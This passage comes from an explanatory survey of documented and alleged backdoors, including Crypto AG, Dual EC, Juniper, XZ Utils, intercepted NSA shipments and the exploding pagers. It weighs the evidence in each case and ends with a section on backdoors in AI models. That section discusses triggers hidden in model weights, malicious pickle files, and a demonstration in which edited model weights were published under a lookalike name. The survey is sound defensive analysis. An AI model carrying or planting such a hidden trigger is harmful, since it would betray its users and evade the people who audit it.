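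Customers also suspected that the machines were compromised. Argentina did so after the Falklands War of 1982, but Crypto sent a mathematician, who secretly worked with the NSA, to say that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the rigging. At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts amid the resulting publicity, but Iran soon resumed its purchases.

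The evidence in the Crypto AG case is very strong. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though some of the history's details about Switzerland were wrong. The committee also found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. Swiss intelligence kept this secret and collected technical details so that it could break the weak devices itself, since anyone who learns how such a weakness was designed can exploit it.

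The committee concluded that Crypto never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought and influence its design. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary and adds further details, describes a second Swiss manufacturer that sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. The Swiss broadcaster SRF identified the manufacturer as Omnisec. The Defence Department discovered the problem between 2002 and 2008 and took measures to correct it.

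### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Encryption also fails if an eavesdropper can predict the random numbers used to make keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) explain how someone could choose its constants in a way that lets them predict its output.

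The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding a point to itself s times multiplies it by s. Two points, P and Q, are public constants, and the generator keeps a secret number s₁ as its internal state. Writing x( ) for the first coordinate of a point, it calculates

next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)
output: r₁ = x(s₁Q), with 2 of its 32 bytes removed

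Now suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. They take the point behind the output, s₁Q, and multiply it by d:

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of this point is the generator's next state, so they can calculate everything it will produce from then on. They have to guess the two missing bytes, but there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities.

As far as anyone knows, calculating d from P and Q is infeasible, and much of modern cryptography relies on this. But whoever creates the constants can pick d first and derive Q from it. This is a real-world counterpart to the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

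Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the danger in 2007. The standard remained in force until September 2013, when the New York Times published a report based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The report strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST then withdrew its recommendation. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything.

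The mathematics proves that the standard allowed a backdoor. Nobody has published the number d for the standard's Q, so the claim that the NSA kept d rests on the leaked documents and the design's oddness.

### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, in October 2008. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In 2013, after the New York Times report, Juniper said its customers were safe because it had generated its own Q and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, before using it.

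Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the program from the released software and found that the second generator, X9.31, never ran in the default configuration. The code that called Dual EC shared a counter with the loop that should have run X9.31. That code set the counter to 32, but the loop ran only while the counter was 31 or less. The loop therefore never ran, and the program returned the raw output of Dual EC, which was still in shared memory. Several experienced researchers missed the bug even though they knew the routine probably contained one.

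Another change in the same release made the raw output easy to collect. When two devices set up a VPN, each sends the other an unencrypted random number called a nonce. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32. A 20-byte nonce would have left an eavesdropper 12 bytes to guess, or 2⁹⁶ possibilities, but a 32-byte nonce contains all 30 bytes of the first output and leaves only 65,536. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The researchers couldn't establish why, or whether anyone knew d for Juniper's Q.

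In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code, replaced Q with a different point, and changed the expected output of a built-in self-test to match. After that, anyone who knew d for the new point could decrypt the traffic. By April 2013 someone had also inserted a fixed password that gave administrator access.

Nobody could distinguish the new Q's output from the old Q's without knowing d, so no test of the firewall's behaviour could have revealed the change. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it in December 2015, over three years after the first alteration.

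To confirm the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and used only the recorded traffic to decrypt connections in three configurations. The alteration isn't in dispute, since Juniper announced it and old copies of the software contain it. The intruder's identity is less certain. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If so, that group changed little more than one constant to take over a weakness that Juniper had installed with an American algorithm.

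Juniper's first repair only restored the old Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

### Network equipment intercepted by the NSA

An attacker who can reach a product on its way to the customer doesn't need the manufacturer's help. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article by the head of one of the agency's departments, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices and took them to a secret location. Employees carefully opened the packages, installed "beacon implants" in the devices, repacked them and sent them on. In one case the implant contacted the NSA several months later, and the agency used the device to explore the customer's network.

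The article became public in May 2014 with photographs of employees working on a box from Cisco, a maker of network equipment. The implants had gone unnoticed partly because the NSA chose individual shipments. Someone might notice a defect in every router of a model, but examining other routers of that model would not reveal an implant in one customer's router. The manufacturer's records would also show that the product left the factory in order.

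In *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco reviewed the allegations and concluded that the document they came from contained no information about specific products or how the implants worked, so customers couldn't use it to check a router. Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) reports that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama and that the company began using false delivery addresses.

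The agency's own account is strong evidence that it did this. The account doesn't include the number of devices, and because it was written for colleagues, its claim that such operations are among the most productive may exaggerate the department's success.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs included in almost every Linux system. A volunteer maintained it largely alone. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes and, over about two years, gained the authority to publish new versions. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor.

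Jia Tan disguised the harmful code as test files for the compression program. The instructions that unpacked it were in the release package that Linux distributors download, but not in the public source code that other programmers were likely to read. The backdoor could target the program that handles remote logins because some Linux systems load the compression library into it.

The trigger was a login attempt containing a command signed with the attacker's private key. Without a valid signature, the login proceeded normally. Even people who read the code and understood exactly what it did couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues had described the same arrangement for a loan model two years earlier.

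Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database, when he noticed that failed logins to his machine were using a surprising amount of processor time. Logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the added code did a lot of work whenever the login program started. He also remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool, traced both problems to the compression library, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first altered version was released. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that companies use.

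The evidence for the XZ Utils backdoor is conclusive because anyone can inspect the altered files. Nobody has publicly established who used the name Jia Tan to add it. Andres Freund discovered the backdoor while investigating a slowdown it caused.

### The pagers of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. In November the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that he had approved the operation.

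The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The New York Times reported that the Budapest firm was a front for Israeli intelligence. If that is right, the attackers supplied the pagers themselves, as the CIA did with Crypto, rather than intercepting a finished product. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had checked the pagers after delivery and found nothing suspicious.

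Hezbollah's pagers are the clearest example of a dormant physical payload. They worked normally for months until a signal activated the payload. The alteration came to light because the attackers used it, although Axios reported that Israel acted when it did for fear that Hezbollah was about to discover it.

### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on server motherboards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. Citing 17 unnamed people, it said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined its boards and found no malicious hardware.

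In a second article in 2021, Bloomberg said that US officials had investigated Supermicro products for years and warned some companies. Supermicro denied this as well. As of September 2026, no technical evidence for the 2018 claim is public.

The claim concerns a physical object on a board that thousands of customers owned, so a single altered board would have settled the matter. The longer nobody produces one, the less likely it is that the attack was widespread. But as with the NSA's interceptions, an attacker may alter only a few devices, and their owners may have reasons to keep quiet. The general method is feasible, but evidence that it was used here is lacking.

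### Undocumented access in an Actel chip

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip that the American company Actel sold to military and commercial customers. They measured the chip's electrical behaviour while sending it commands through its test port, and found undocumented commands that were unlocked by a secret key. Anyone with the key and a connection to the chip could read or change a configuration that the customer believed was protected.

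Some early news coverage described this as a Chinese backdoor in an American military chip, but Skorobogatov and Woods attributed it to Actel's own design. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied building in any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the access was an internal test facility, disabled in all shipped devices. Other engineers argued that the commands were an ordinary debugging feature. Manufacturers need such access to test chips and analyse failures, and many leave it in place behind a password.

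Both sides largely agree that hidden commands existed, and mostly dispute the designer's intention and whether the protection was good enough. The difference in intention may matter little to a customer, because an attacker who obtains the key gets the same access whether the designer wanted a backdoor or a convenient way to test chips. A similar question arose the same year over two phones from the Chinese company ZTE, both of which had a fixed password that gave complete control of the device.

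### Inverters, buses and the H20

Three disputes from 2025 also concern access that a manufacturer could misuse. In May Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the electricity grid. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall that a power company uses to isolate the equipment. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who didn't identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the smearing of China's achievements. A radio could be there for maintenance, or because the manufacturer used a standard part that includes one. Other engineers can't check without the model numbers.

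The Norwegian case is better documented because the owner ran the test and published the result. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older Dutch one in a disused mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere. It found that Yutong could update the bus's software and run diagnostics over the mobile network, and could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus, though it couldn't steer it. Ruter reported no sign that anyone had misused the connection. Yutong said it used vehicle data for maintenance and followed local law. Many modern vehicles receive updates this way, so the finding concerns how much a customer must trust a supplier, not a concealed alteration.

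In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the US company Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or "kill switches", and argued that adding them would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. The regulator published no technical findings for other researchers to test. The two governments were also negotiating over chip exports at the time, so both sides had reasons other than safety for what they said about the chip.

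### The cases compared

| Case | Alteration and stage | Why it went unnoticed | How it came to light | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Weak algorithms, in design | Output looked random; the owners controlled the company | Engineers' and customers' suspicions, then leaked histories | Very strong |
| Dual EC | Constants that allow a secret key, in a public standard | Only the holder of the key can use it | Cryptographers' analysis, then leaked documents | Proven weakness; strong but indirect evidence of intent |
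| Juniper, 2012 | A replaced constant, in the source code | Output looked the same | Internal code review | Conclusive on the change, weaker on the culprit |
| NSA interception | Implants, in transit | Only selected shipments affected | Leaked documents | Strong |
| XZ Utils | Hidden code, in the release package | Disguised as test files; trigger needs a private key | A slow login | Conclusive, culprit unknown |
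| Pagers | Explosives, in manufacture | Normal function until activated | The attack itself | Conclusive |
| Supermicro | Alleged added chips, in board manufacture | Said to be tiny | Unnamed sources | Unsubstantiated |
| Actel | Undocumented commands, in design | Absent from the documentation | Laboratory examination | Strong on the access, disputed on intent |
| Solar inverters | Reported extra radios, stage unknown | Absent from the documentation | Experts took devices apart, according to unnamed sources | Weak in public |
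| Yutong buses | Remote access, in design | Part of a maintenance system | Owner's test | Strong on the access, no sign of misuse |
| Nvidia H20 | Suspected tracking or shutdown, in design | – | Regulator's questions | No technical evidence published |

### Chip foundries and AI models

None of these cases involves a Trojan added at a chip foundry, the attack that many laboratory experiments with altered chips imitate. The Actel case concerns a chip's circuitry, but the researchers who found the access blamed the designer. These cases therefore don't contradict Becker and colleagues' 2013 statement that nobody had found a real hardware Trojan. The attackers in the established cases could own the manufacturer, influence a standard, join a software project or open a parcel. These options were easier than a foundry attack because none requires reverse-engineering a chip's layout before a delivery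 date.

None of the cases involves a trigger planted in the weights of a widely used AI model either. In their search for expired domains, Carlini and colleagues found no sign of poisoning in the image datasets they covered, and CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek's code doesn't establish that anyone intended the effect. This evidence is narrow, and the detectors described earlier can't guarantee that a large language model has no backdoor, so one could be in use without anyone having confirmed it.

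Reports of "malicious AI models" often concern harmful code packaged with a model file rather than a flaw in the model itself. Programmers who use the Python language often save models in a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. A computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file, before anyone uses the model. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with such code on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. One of them gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Some of the others may have been researchers' experiments.

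Malicious code packaged in a model file is ordinary malware. A scanner can look for suspicious instructions without running the model, and developers can avoid most of the problem by using a format that stores only numbers. Neither measure helps against a backdoor in the weights. Because weights are numbers, they would pass the scan, and converting the file to a safer format would copy the backdoor exactly. Fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor in the weights, but it doesn't protect against packaged code, which has already run by then.

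In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. The demonstration shows that a tampered model can be published this way. Mithril announced what it had done, so the case is not evidence that an attacker has done the same.

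### How people discovered the known cases

No customer discovered any of the established alterations through routine tests on delivery. Hezbollah's checks missed the alterations to its pagers, and an accredited laboratory certified Juniper's software. For Dual EC and XZ Utils, this is to be expected from the proofs about secret keys, because the payload depends on a number that the tester doesn't have.

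Examining the design was more successful. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to find the weakness in Dual EC, and Juniper's reviewers found the altered code by reading it. Crypto's engineers saw that the algorithms were weak because they had the designs. But Shumow and Ferguson couldn't show that anyone had the key, and Crypto's engineers didn't know who owned their company. Leaked documents supplied much of the missing information in both cases, after six years for Dual EC and several decades for Crypto.

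Finding the XZ Utils backdoor depended on chance, though Freund was also unusually well placed to do it. He had precise login times from before and after the backdoored version was installed, the source code of nearly everything on his machine, and the skill to trace the delay to its cause. The owner of a sealed router has none of these. Google finds defective processors in a similar way, by noticing that one machine behaves differently and investigating why. At the start, the investigator doesn't know whether an anomaly comes from a deliberate flaw or an accidental one.

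### How secrecy biases the record

The public record is incomplete because victims don't notice a successful alteration, and a company or government that finds one may choose not to disclose it. Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 that Crypto's cipher machines were rigged, and it exploited the weakness instead of announcing it. Intelligence services in several other European countries also knew. A 1990 count of known cases of rigged cipher machines would not have included the Crypto operation, which at times in the 1980s supplied about 40% of the foreign diplomatic messages that the NSA decoded.

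The known cases are also not a representative sample of attackers. Much of the best evidence concerns the United States because its agencies' documents leaked, while documents from other countries' services have rarely become public in such detail. The record is therefore weak evidence of which countries tamper with products most often. The known cases may also have been less well hidden than the rest, like the one discovered because of a slow login.

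Secrecy also lets weak accusations survive. When sources are anonymous and the evidence is said to be classified, outsiders can neither confirm nor refute the claim. Governments and companies also gain from suspicion of a foreign competitor. According to Miller, Crypto's secret owners ran smear campaigns against rival manufacturers to protect the company's sales. Almost any complex product contains undocumented test commands or maintenance connections, and an examiner looking for backdoors may well report them as backdoors.

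A company's denial is weak evidence because innocent and guilty companies both usually issue one. In 1994 Crypto's chief executive appeared on Swiss television and disputed accusations that he knew to be true. The CIA history judged him credible and thought that his appearance might have saved the operation. Juniper's assurance in 2013 was also wrong, although the person who wrote it may have believed it. A published file or an altered device that others can examine is much better evidence. The XZ Utils case was settled within days because the files were public, while the Supermicro case remains unproven after eight years because no altered device has been made available for examination.
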